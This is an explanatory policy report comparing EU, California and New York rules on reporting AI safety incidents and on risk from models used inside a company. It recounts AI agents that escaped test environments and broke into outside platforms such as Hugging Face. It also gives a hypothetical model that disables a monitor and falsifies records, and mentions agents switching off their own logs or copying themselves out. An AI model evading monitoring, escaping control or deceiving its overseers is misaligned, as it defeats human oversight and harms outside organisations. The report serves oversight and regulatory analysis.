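Legal commentators disagree about whether the attack was reportable under the EU AI Act. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was, but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act may not have required OpenAI's report.

The Act may not cover a model that is still being tested, because its duties fall on providers that place models on the EU market. CBS News reported that the test involved two models, one of which OpenAI had not released. The argument against reporting is weaker for the released model, because OpenAI already had duties under the Act for it. The duty to report would be less clear if a future escape involved only an unreleased model, even though companies' newest models are often their most capable.

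In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, and noted that lawyers contested the Act's reach. The office has asked both companies for detailed information about the incidents, according to *Hugging-Face-Hack* (Stegmüller). The attack came a few weeks before the Commission gained the power to enforce the duty to report.

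### Whom the companies told

European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials gave no exact dates, but this puts OpenAI's notice before 21 July and Anthropic's before 30 July. They expected more information from both companies and had not decided whether to follow up formally.

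An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, KQED reported. KQED's account of the statement does not name the authorities, so it does not show whether they included Cal OES.

In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on the RubyGems incident, a later discovery named after a public library of software packages (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office did know about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv noted that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

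The Code specifies what a report must contain, but in an informal conversation the company chooses what to say. An official who hears about an incident informally can ask questions, but may not know which ones to ask.

The public also depended on voluntary disclosure. METR and Redwood could investigate only because OpenAI gave them access, and they accepted limits on what they would examine. Mission Local reported that their investigation covered 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had investigated and fixed the problem, which are among the questions a regulator would most want answered.

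### Proposals to change California's law

On 22 August, OpenAI called for California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. It described these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around a developer's internal controls.

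The Hugging Face attack fits OpenAI's description of a serious incident almost exactly. But the proposal, as Engadget quoted it, would require companies to watch for such conduct, not to report it to Cal OES. A company could detect and stop an attack by its agents without having to report it, unless legislators also changed the definition of a reportable incident.

Engadget called the statement a "surprising 180" and wrote that OpenAI had opposed the bill in 2024, but the bill OpenAI opposed that year was SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026), OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 asking him to align state rules with federal and international ones and warning about the cost of fragmented regulation, but did not mention SB 53 by name. Diario TI therefore saw a change of emphasis rather than a formal reversal on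 that law.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, became more critical over the summer. In July he told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong but that the work was not finished. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Calvin argued that the audits could have helped prevent such losses of control. A spokesperson for Newsom replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

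Newsom began that update on 18 September, when he signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*. He told the state's Government Operations Agency to consult Cal OES and national experts and to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. He asked them to consider a new definition of critical safety incidents that would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", covering those that large developers had recently reported. The order did not change the definition, which only the Legislature can do. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* reported that advocates of tighter regulation wanted a lower threshold for the same reason.

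The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November. Its outside advisers were Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office; Rob Reich of Stanford University; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; and Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer. According to CalMatters, the report recommends that companies report a wider range of AI safety incidents to government agencies, and that they report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days. If the Legislature agreed, California's deadline would be shorter than New York's 72 hours.

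The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) links the proposals to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. It also proposes letting officials order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. Cal OES would have to investigate after each such order, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, whereas under SB 53 the office mainly receives what developers send.

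None of this is binding. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, when they were due back in Sacramento. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with them to put "full incident reporting" into law. Wiener will not be in the state Senate to write the next version, because voters elected him to Congress in November.

### How low should the threshold be?

The main argument for a high threshold is that a small office can read only so many reports. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the state in Bonta's lawsuit, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a lower threshold covered such cases and five large developers each had a similar number, Cal OES would receive about 400 reports. Many might describe an agent that left its test environment and did nothing harmful, and officials could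 miss the serious case among them. Calvin himself told KQED that AI models will try to break out of their test environments in some circumstances.

Industry groups also object to the cost. When Newsom signed SB 53, the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, complained that companies would spend time and money "preparing for hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). A low reporting threshold that covered escapes during tests could discourage testing.

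The 80 incidents are also the best argument for a lower threshold. NPR reported that the number was higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The state learned the number because the Attorney General's office had opened an investigation, after an attack that Hugging Face had already made public. OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge. If so, the state knows very little about how often such incidents happen at the other laboratories. KQED pointed out in July that other developers' silence did not mean they had no such incidents, and Meta's later disclosure confirmed this.

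The Chamber of Progress's complaint predates the Hugging Face attack and does not fit it well, because a break-in at another company is a demonstrable harm even if nobody is injured. The complaint is more persuasive for escapes that never reach an outside system.

Legislators could require developers to report every case in which their agents entered someone else's systems without permission, which is close to OpenAI's description of a serious incident. Escapes that stayed inside the company could go into a periodic count, with details only for the worst. Cal OES would then read far fewer individual reports but would still see whether escapes were becoming more common. The count would include only the escapes each company detected, so a company that monitored carefully would look worse than one that did not.

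The same weakness affects the proposed 48-hour deadline. Under SB 53, the reporting period starts when a developer discovers an incident, and some agents had gone undetected for months, according to Newsom's order. NPR reported that OpenAI had admitted failing to monitor its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important. A duty to monitor would have made a difference during those months and a shorter deadline would not, so OpenAI's proposal and the state's would work better together than either would alone. A 48-hour deadline would also often make companies file before they understood what had happened, and SB 53 does not require them to correct or complete a report afterwards.

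## Summaries of risk from models used inside the company

Large frontier developers could include a periodic count of escapes in the internal-use summary they already owe to Cal OES and will owe to New York's DFS office from January 2027. Both laws leave the content largely to the developer, so one company might report every escape while another reports none.

### Why in-house use has its own filing

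A new model needs access to the company's own systems to write and run code, manage experiments or search internal files for engineers. If it misbehaves, it could tamper with security software or with the training of its successor. The company does not have to publish a transparency report until it deploys the model, which may be months later. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment, so the company can bring in outside testers without publishing a report.

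An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required developers to publish any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July. Developers could have blacked out sensitive passages if they explained why. Their safety protocols, also public, would have stated in days how often they would report.

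The September version replaced publication of the assessments with a confidential summary to Cal OES. In its analysis of that version, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the change among several that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The change also keeps the filing schedule from the public, because a developer now has to tell only Cal OES how often it will file.

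Some opponents still objected. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's final debate, quotes a joint letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups called the three-month interval unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the summaries from Cal OES. The second objection is reasonable, because a summary explaining how a model got around its monitoring would help an attacker. However, the groups supported it with Bommasani and colleagues' advice to disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully, and that same report accepted confidential filing. The objection to the interval is weaker, because a company that finds three months too short can set a different one.

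### What California's wording leaves open

Under California's SB 53, a developer must send Cal OES "a summary" of "any assessment" it has made of the catastrophic risk that its own "internal use" of its frontier models creates. The summary is due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer sets and communicates to Cal OES in writing. The law defines catastrophic risk but not the quoted terms.

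SB 53 sets no minimum length or content for "a summary". Cal OES's page about its reporting portal quotes the duty and adds no instructions on what to include. The law is more specific about the public transparency report, listing what a large developer must summarise. An internal-use summary might be two sentences stating that the company had assessed its newest model and found the risk acceptable. The ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk would make it risky to hide a serious finding this way, but it would not stop a company from writing a summary that is true and too brief to be useful.

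The redaction rules don't help Cal OES either, because they apply only to documents that a developer publishes. A company doesn't have to disclose that it left something out of its summary, and SB 53 doesn't require it to keep the assessment it summarised.

The internal-use duty covers "any assessment", whereas the transparency report covers only assessments that a company carries out under its published framework. A one-off study by a research team or a consultant should therefore count towards the internal-use duty too. But a company that assessed nothing between April and June would have nothing to summarise, and SB 53 does not require it to tell Cal OES so. An official who received nothing in June could not tell whether the company had made no assessment or had failed to send a summary.

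A company cannot easily avoid assessments altogether. Its framework must describe how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and how it reviews its assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally". SB 53 requires the company to follow its framework, so a company that promises an assessment before every such decision has to make one and then summarise it. However, the company writes the framework and can promise less. It also decides what "extensively" means, and a trial by a few dozen engineers might not qualify.

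One clause of SB 53 describes the filings as summaries of assessments of "the potential for catastrophic risk", and an assessment that finds little potential still fits that description. A company would therefore have a weaker case for arguing that a reassuring assessment does not count because the definition of catastrophic risk covers only "foreseeable and material" risks and the company found none.

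A finding is more likely to be left out of the summary because of how the company labels it. If an agent switched off its own activity log, the company might record this as a software bug or a security review and never connect it with catastrophic risk. Similarly, OpenAI reportedly admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but SB 53 would require a summary to cover those events only if the company had discussed them in an assessment.

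"Internal use" includes the use of released models. Engineers who write code with the same model that customers buy are using it internally, so the duty continues after release. It is less clear whether tests count. The definition of catastrophic risk lists "development, storage, use, or deployment" as separate activities, which suggests that testing a model during development is not using it. On that reading, a company could leave out an assessment of risks from a hacking test like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face. The best argument that tests do count is that the framework's section on internal use must address models that circumvent oversight, and companies often discover such behavior in tests. It is also unclear whether lending a model to outside evaluators counts, because the loan is neither a deployment nor clearly internal.

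SB 53 doesn't set calendar dates for the three-month schedule or specify what period each summary must cover. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, so a company counting from that day would have sent its first summary around the end of March.

A company that prefers another schedule must inform Cal OES in writing but does not need its approval. Cal OES has no power to define "reasonable" by regulation. If the Attorney General thought a schedule too slow, he could sue and a court would decide. A company that wanted to file once a year could point out that SB 53 requires it to review its framework only once a year. The Attorney General could answer that legislators chose three months as the norm, and that a company might adopt a model and replace it within a year. The Attorney General's argument seems stronger, at least against a company that adopts new models every few months.

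Some alternatives would serve the state better than the default quarterly schedule. For example, Cal OES would learn of a problem sooner if a company committed to filing each summary within two weeks of finishing the assessment.

The phrase "with written updates, as appropriate" is also ambiguous. It follows the words about communicating the schedule, so it probably means that a company must tell Cal OES when the schedule changes. It could also mean that the company must send updates about risks between summaries. That duty would matter a great deal if the company filed only once a year, but the word order makes this reading less natural.

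### How New York's version differs

New York copied most of this wording. According to the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the developer may request another reasonable schedule, but the DFS office must agree to it. The law firm Davis Polk describes the result as a filing every three months unless the department accepts another schedule. A company could therefore have a yearly schedule in California and a quarterly one in New York. It would then gain little from the California schedule, since it would already have written the quarterly summaries. In practice, New York's decision may determine how often companies write summaries for both states.

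That works only if the developer builds, deploys or operates the model at least partly in New York, which is not certain for a model used only inside the company. A developer that trained a model in Texas and let only its San Francisco staff use it might not owe New York a summary about it before release. If one engineer in Manhattan worked with the model, the developer would probably be operating it partly in New York. The DFS office will at least know which companies to ask, because the companies' disclosure statements list their New York offices.

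New York also requires slightly more detail in companies' public frameworks. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles risk from internal use, while California's law requires only a description of the company's approach. Most companies will probably write one framework for both states.

The DFS office's power to make rules could matter more. Under the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026), the office could set minimum contents for a summary, such as the model's name, the main findings and any change the company made in response. It could also require a company to state when it had made no assessment, which would remove the ambiguity of the silence in June. Cal OES could not do the same without the Legislature.

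### How far the EU rules reach

The EU AI Act has no equivalent of the internal-use summary. The Act's duties on general-purpose models begin only when a provider places a model on the EU market, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before then.

The Act's preamble makes the position less certain. Under Recital 97, the duties on models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties because of the harm they could do. It then excludes models that companies use for research, development and prototyping before placing them on the market.

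The Act's binding articles better fit a narrow reading, in which the duties depend on placing a model on the market. The word "always" could support a broader reading, in which the most capable models are covered even if they never leave the company, but opponents could reply that a recital helps to interpret the Act and cannot create a duty. Under the narrow reading, a company could use an unreleased model to write code for months without telling the AI Office what it had learned about the risks. The company's position would be much weaker if the model also ran part of a service for customers, because that use would no longer be purely internal.

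The AI Office may still learn early that a model exists, because a company may have to notify the Commission about the computing threshold while it is still training the model. But the notification concerns whether the model counts as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and the company need not report how the model behaves when its engineers use it.

Once a model is released, the EU AI Act requires its provider to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, sale or use. A provider that keeps using the model in-house should therefore consider the risks of that use too. Signatories to the Code of Practice send the AI Office their first Model Report around the time of release.

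### What developers have disclosed

Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53's requirements. According to Anthropic's announcement, the framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, AI sabotage, and loss of control, and it sorts models' capabilities into tiers. Sabotage and loss of control are especially relevant to in-house use, because a model needs access to a company's systems before it can sabotage the company's work. The framework describes which dangers Anthropic looks for but does not report what it found in a particular quarter.

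When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it listed the confidential summaries on "internally-deployed models" among the bill's requirements and wrote that these requirements would formalise what it and many other companies already did. The examples in its letter to legislators were its published policy on managing risk as models become more capable and its system cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits. Neither is a regular report to a government on in-house use, so the letter doesn't show that companies were already making such reports.

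No developer appears to have announced its filing schedule or confirmed that it has sent a summary, and SB 53 doesn't require either. Bauer-Kahan's complaint in August that nobody could tell whether companies were complying applies especially to these summaries, because a company that regularly assesses its in-house models should be filing regularly, whereas it may go years without a reportable incident. Cal OES could publish the number of companies that filed each quarter, and developers could publish their filing dates, without revealing anything about the models.

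### An example: seven months in-house

Suppose a large frontier developer with offices in San Francisco and Manhattan gives its newest frontier model to its engineers on 1 February 2027 and releases it on 15 September. The company assessed the risks of internal use in January. In May it tests whether the model will deceive its overseers, and the model switches off a monitoring program and falsifies the record. The company restricts the model's access to the company's systems and assesses the risk again in early June. It makes further assessments in August, before release, and again in November because its engineers are still using the model.

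The company does not have to report the May result as a critical safety incident, because both states exclude deception in a test designed to elicit it. The internal-use summary is therefore the only filing from which the states would learn of the result before release. The table is based on the assumption that default filings fall on the last day of each calendar quarter and that a company on a yearly schedule files on 31 December.

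| Date in 2027 | Each state receives, quarterly schedule | Each state receives, yearly schedule | The public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Nothing | Nothing | The company's general framework, already on its website |
| 31 March | Summary of the January assessment | Nothing | Nothing new |
| 30 June | Summary of the June assessment, made after the deception test | Nothing | Nothing new |
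| 15 September | Nothing | Nothing | Transparency report on the model |
| 30 September | Summary of the August assessment | Nothing | Nothing new |
| 31 December | Summary of the November assessment | One summary of all four assessments | Nothing new |

On the quarterly schedule, officials in both states should learn about the deception within two months of the test, while the model is still in-house. They could then ask the company what it has changed and whether it still plans to release the model in September. On the yearly schedule, they would learn about it more than seven months after the test, when customers would have been using the model since the autumn. The company could adopt the yearly schedule in California by writing to Cal OES, but in New York it would need the DFS office's agreement.

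Whether the public learns about the test in September depends on a disputed reading of the law. The transparency report must summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments the company made of the model under its framework. Since the framework has to cover internal use, the June assessment seems to belong in the report. The company could argue that legislators deliberately removed internal-use assessments from the public documents in September 2025. It could also include the June assessment but redact the details on security grounds. A company on the yearly schedule that included the result would tell the public more than three months before it told the state.

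If the company decided in August not to release the model but kept using it in-house, it would not have to publish a transparency report. Cal OES's yearly report covers only critical safety incidents, so the May test would not appear there either, even anonymously. The public would still have only the general framework.

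## What developers must send the EU AI Office

A company that releases a frontier model in Europe usually has to tell the AI Office far more about it than it tells California or New York. The AI Act requires the company to notify the Office and, if asked, to provide technical documents. A company that has signed the Code of Practice also sends a safety framework before release and a Model Report at release, both without being asked.

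| Document | Who must provide it | Deadline | How the AI Office gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Provider of any model that meets the computing threshold | Two weeks after the model meets the threshold, or after the provider knows that it will | Automatically |
| Technical documentation | All providers of models with systemic risk | Always up to date; the request sets the date for handing it over | On request |
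| Safety and security framework | Code signatories | Confirmed within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release; sent within five business days of confirmation | Automatically |
| Model Report | Code signatories | By release, or in some cases up to 15 business days later | Automatically |
| Updated Model Report | Code signatories | Within five business days of confirmation; at least every six months for the most capable models | Automatically |
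| Records of evaluations, safeguards and key decisions | Code signatories | Always up to date | On request |

### Notifying the Commission

The two-week notification period can begin before the company has trained the model, because a company that plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations already knows it will pass the 10^25 threshold. The notification need only contain information showing that the model meets the threshold.

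According to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 52*, the Commission rejects a provider's arguments that its model poses no systemic risk if it finds them insufficiently substantiated. The model then counts as one with systemic risk. The article sets no deadline for this decision. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model, the Commission can designate it on its own initiative after learning of it. Providers of designated models can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

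The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the Commission to narrow this group of models. In a statement in the *Safety & Security Chapter* hosted by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety advocacy group, they said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. Officials would spend time reading reports on so many models without learning much about the most dangerous ones. The European Commission says the threshold is under review.

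### Documentation that the AI Office must request

Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to draw up technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt, except for models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*.

Annex XI of the Act requires providers to document at least the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture, number of parameters, training method, training data, computing power used and energy consumed. Providers of models with systemic risk must also describe in detail how they evaluated the model and what they found. Where relevant, they must describe their adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

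Code signatories keep further records for at least ten years after a model's release. These describe in detail the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards, and how it fits into larger software systems. A signatory must also record the key decisions in its risk assessment to show the AI Office that it followed the Code. It may keep these records in different places and compile them when the AI Office asks.

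The Act doesn't set a fixed deadline for handing over the documentation. Each formal request must specify one, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The AI Office sent its first requests in August 2026 and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

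When companies keep the documents themselves, officials don't have to store thousands of pages they may never need, and there are fewer copies to steal. But officials need a reason to ask for the documents, so a worrying test result could sit in a company's files for years if nothing else about the model attracted attention. The Code reduces this problem by requiring signatories to send their most important findings without being asked.

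### The framework

A signatory's safety and security framework describes how the company manages systemic risk across all its models. It resembles the framework that California requires large developers to publish, but the AI Office receives an unredacted copy.

The framework centres on the company's risk tiers, which are measurable levels of a model's capability. For example, a company might set one tier where a model could help a biology student make a known pathogen, and a higher tier where it could help an expert design a new one. The framework must explain the tiers, describe in general terms which safeguards the company would need at each, and justify how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

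The company must also estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, with its assumptions. California's law requires no such forecast. The forecast could be one of the most useful things the AI Office receives, because officials could prepare for a dangerous capability before any model had it.

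The framework must state who in the company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The Code distinguishes between overseeing the process, managing the risks, monitoring how well others manage them, and giving the board assurance that the arrangement works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) includes a detailed checklist for dividing these responsibilities.

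Signatories must reassess their framework at least every 12 months after releasing a model, and sooner if they have reason to think the framework has become inadequate or that they are not following it. The reassessment must list any times the company broke its own rules and explain why. The Code requires the company to send the AI Office the framework and its updates, including a log of what changed and why, but not the reassessment. A company that broke a rule and left its framework unchanged might therefore not have to report this unprompted, although the AI Office could ask for its records.

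### What a Model Report contains

The Model Report presents the company's argument and evidence for releasing a particular model. It first describes the model, including how the company trained it, how it differs from the company's earlier models and how the company expects people to use it. The company must specify the principles it wants the model to follow, the topics on which the model should refuse to help, and the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any user input. If the company has used the model to develop, supervise or test other models, it must describe that too.

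**Risk identification.** Every signatory has to consider four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The company must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to democratic processes or the environment, and explain how it searched for them. For each risk it finds, it models how the harm could occur and estimates how likely and severe it would be. The Code allows these estimates to be labels such as "moderate" instead of numbers, so two companies could give the same label to very different levels of danger.

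**Evaluation results.** The report must include all test results that help explain the model's systemic risks. It must also describe the tasks, the scoring and how the results compare with those of humans, where that comparison makes sense. The company must compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have done everything they can to bring out the model's full abilities. The difference shows how much the company relies on its safeguards.

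The company must also supply at least five randomly chosen samples of what the model received and produced in each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. These samples let officials check the company's interpretation of the results. For example, a model might score badly on a hacking test because it could not hack, because it refused to try or because the test software crashed, and the samples could show which. Five samples from a test with thousands of tasks are unlikely to reveal a rare failure, so the right to ask for more is important.

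**Safeguards.** The company must describe every safety measure it has put in place, the limits of each, and how it protects the model from theft. It must name the attackers it aims to keep out, which must include a criminal group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Insiders also count as attackers, and the Code defines them to include AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems.

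**Accepting the remaining risk.** The company must explain in detail why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It has to leave a safety margin for errors, such as tests that underestimated the model or safeguards that users learn to get around. It must also describe how it decided to go ahead with the release and list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. The AI Office can check for these conditions after release. For example, if a company wrote that its justification depended on a filter catching nearly all requests about pathogens, evidence that users were routinely defeating the filter would undermine that justification.

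The report describes in general terms how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models in that work. The company must also report discoveries that could change the risks beyond this model, such as a more efficient way of training models or signs that people can no longer easily follow the written reasoning a model produces before it answers.

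All this detail depends on the company's choices. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argued that companies decide what "safe" means, which tests count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposed a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

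Her criticism is only partly fair to the Code, since signatories must justify their criteria for accepting risk and keep records of their key decisions. But she is right that the results are hard to compare, because each company defines its own tiers. An official with two Model Reports might not be able to tell whether one company had released a more dangerous model or had set its tiers lower.

### Outside evaluators

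Signatories must test the model themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. The evaluators must have expertise in the relevant risk and no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. The company must give them adequate access, including to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. It must also give them enough time, and the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

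The Model Report must include any available reports by these evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and explain why the company chose these evaluators. The company must also either describe what access they had or arrange for them to send that information directly to the AI Office. Direct reporting matters because an evaluator who had three days and a heavily filtered model may describe the test differently from the company that arranged it.

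A company can release a model without outside testing if it searched early and found nobody qualified. It must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the omission in its Model Report. How often companies can use this exception will depend on how many evaluators count as qualified. The AI Office held a workshop on the question and published the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

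The Code also does not require outside testing for a "similarly safe or safer model". Such a model must score no higher than an earlier reference model on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor differences that do not materially raise the risk, and must not pose materially different risks. A smaller, cheaper version of a company's existing flagship might qualify. Any model released before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as the reference, even if it never went through the Code's full assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Using one of these older models as the reference is unlikely to help the developer of a new flagship, because flagships of late 2026 are much more capable than anything released before the Code.

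### Deadlines and updates

Suppose a signatory decides on 1 March 2027 to train its first model above 10^25 operations. It must notify the Commission by 15 March. If it notifies on that day, it must confirm its framework by 12 April and send it to the AI Office by 19 April. Confirming the framework means giving it all the approvals that the signatory's own rules require. If the signatory releases the model on 15 September, its Model Report is due by that day.

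The AI Office does not approve the report, and the company does not have to wait for officials to read it. The Code allows a company to send the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The company in the example could therefore send its report as late as 6 October. It would have to provide an interim report immediately, with its justification for accepting the risks and any discoveries that change the risks more widely. Officials would know the company's reasons at the start but might not see the test results until customers had been using the model for three weeks.

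After release, the company must update the report whenever it has reason to think its justification has been seriously weakened. Reasons could include new abilities, access to new tools, a serious incident, a near miss or better testing methods. If the company causes the change, for example by training the model further, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version.

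For its most capable models, a signatory must send an updated report at least every six months, so the company in the example would have to send one by 15 March 2028. The company can skip this update if the model has not changed, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. Small and medium-sized companies may send less detailed reports.

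### What signatories must publish

The AI Office receives the Model Report with no redactions except those that national security laws require. Signatories only have to publish summaries of their framework and Model Reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A summary of a Model Report must describe the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment in general terms.

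The Code does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary or how soon a summary must appear. In practice the company decides first. It could argue that telling the public about a model's ability to help with cyberattacks would increase the risk. A critic could answer that publication helps to reduce the risk because outside researchers can't find mistakes in an assessment they have never seen. The condition covers assessing risks as well as reducing them, which supports the critic's argument, but a company could still publish very little under the current wording.

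A company may remove sensitive commercial information from its published summary, along with anything that would make its safeguards less effective. Unlike California's SB 53, the Code doesn't require the company to describe what it removed or why, so a reader may be unable to tell whether it left out a serious finding or had none to report. The company doesn't have to publish a summary for a similarly safe or safer model.

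Companies can also publish information about their compliance. In *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, Daws (2026) reports that OpenAI publicly outlined how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code as enforcement approached in July 2026. Such an outline explains a company's methods but doesn't include the results for a particular model, which go in its Model Report.

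The public may learn more from outside researchers, who could publish a weakness that a company left out of its own summary. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code. Signatories can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions. They also can't delay or block publication of the findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

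### Who has signed the Code

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the other signatories do not build models powerful enough for the safety chapter to apply.

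Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It must therefore send the AI Office the same framework and Model Reports as OpenAI or Anthropic, but show in another way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. xAI called the copyright provisions "an over-reach" and other parts of the rules deeply harmful to innovation, according to Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code*.

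Meta refused to sign and said that the Code restricted innovation. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list either.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, any provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. A provider that follows neither the Code nor an official European technical standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. The Act doesn't define "adequate", so a company that submitted its own safety policy and test results could not know in advance whether the Commission would accept them.

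The AI Office would have to ask a non-signatory such as Meta for much of what it receives automatically from a signatory such as OpenAI. Article 55 does not mention a framework or a Model Report, so a non-signatory doesn't have to send either on release day. It must still notify the Commission of the model, report serious incidents and provide its technical documentation on request.

The Commission encourages companies to sign the Code of Practice by promising them less administrative work and more legal certainty. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories were also expected to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. However, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), written by the drafting experts, states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of meeting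 the Act's obligations. Only a harmonised European standard, once there is one, would give companies a legal presumption that they comply.

### What California receives for the same release

Suppose the same company has enough revenue to count as a large frontier developer and trained its model with more than 10^26 operations. Cal OES officials can read its transparency report online like anyone else, but SB 53 does not require the company to file anything privately about the release itself.

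| Subject | AI Office, from a Code signatory | Cal OES |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation and any other systemic risk the company identifies | Catastrophic risks as state law defines them |
| Test results | All results relevant to systemic risk, with methods and random samples | A summary in the public transparency report |
| Outside evaluators | Their available reports, and what access they had | A summary of their role in the public transparency report |
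| Accepting the remaining risk | A detailed justification and the conditions under which it would fail | No separate justification required |
| Plans for the model | A general description covering the next six months | Not required |
| Use inside the company | A description of how the company has used the model | A private summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from in-house use |
| Redactions | Only those that national security laws require | The company may redact the public report and decides what to put in the private summary |

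Officials at the EU AI Office could use the test results and samples to question a company's conclusion that its model was safe. California officials would have the conclusion and a summary of the tests, so it would be much harder for them to tell whether the company had tested badly or misread its results.

California's rules are better in other respects. They require every frontier developer to publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, without a test of whether publication is necessary, whereas the EU's Model Report depends on the company choosing to sign a voluntary code. California's internal-use summaries can also arrive months before a Model Report is due.

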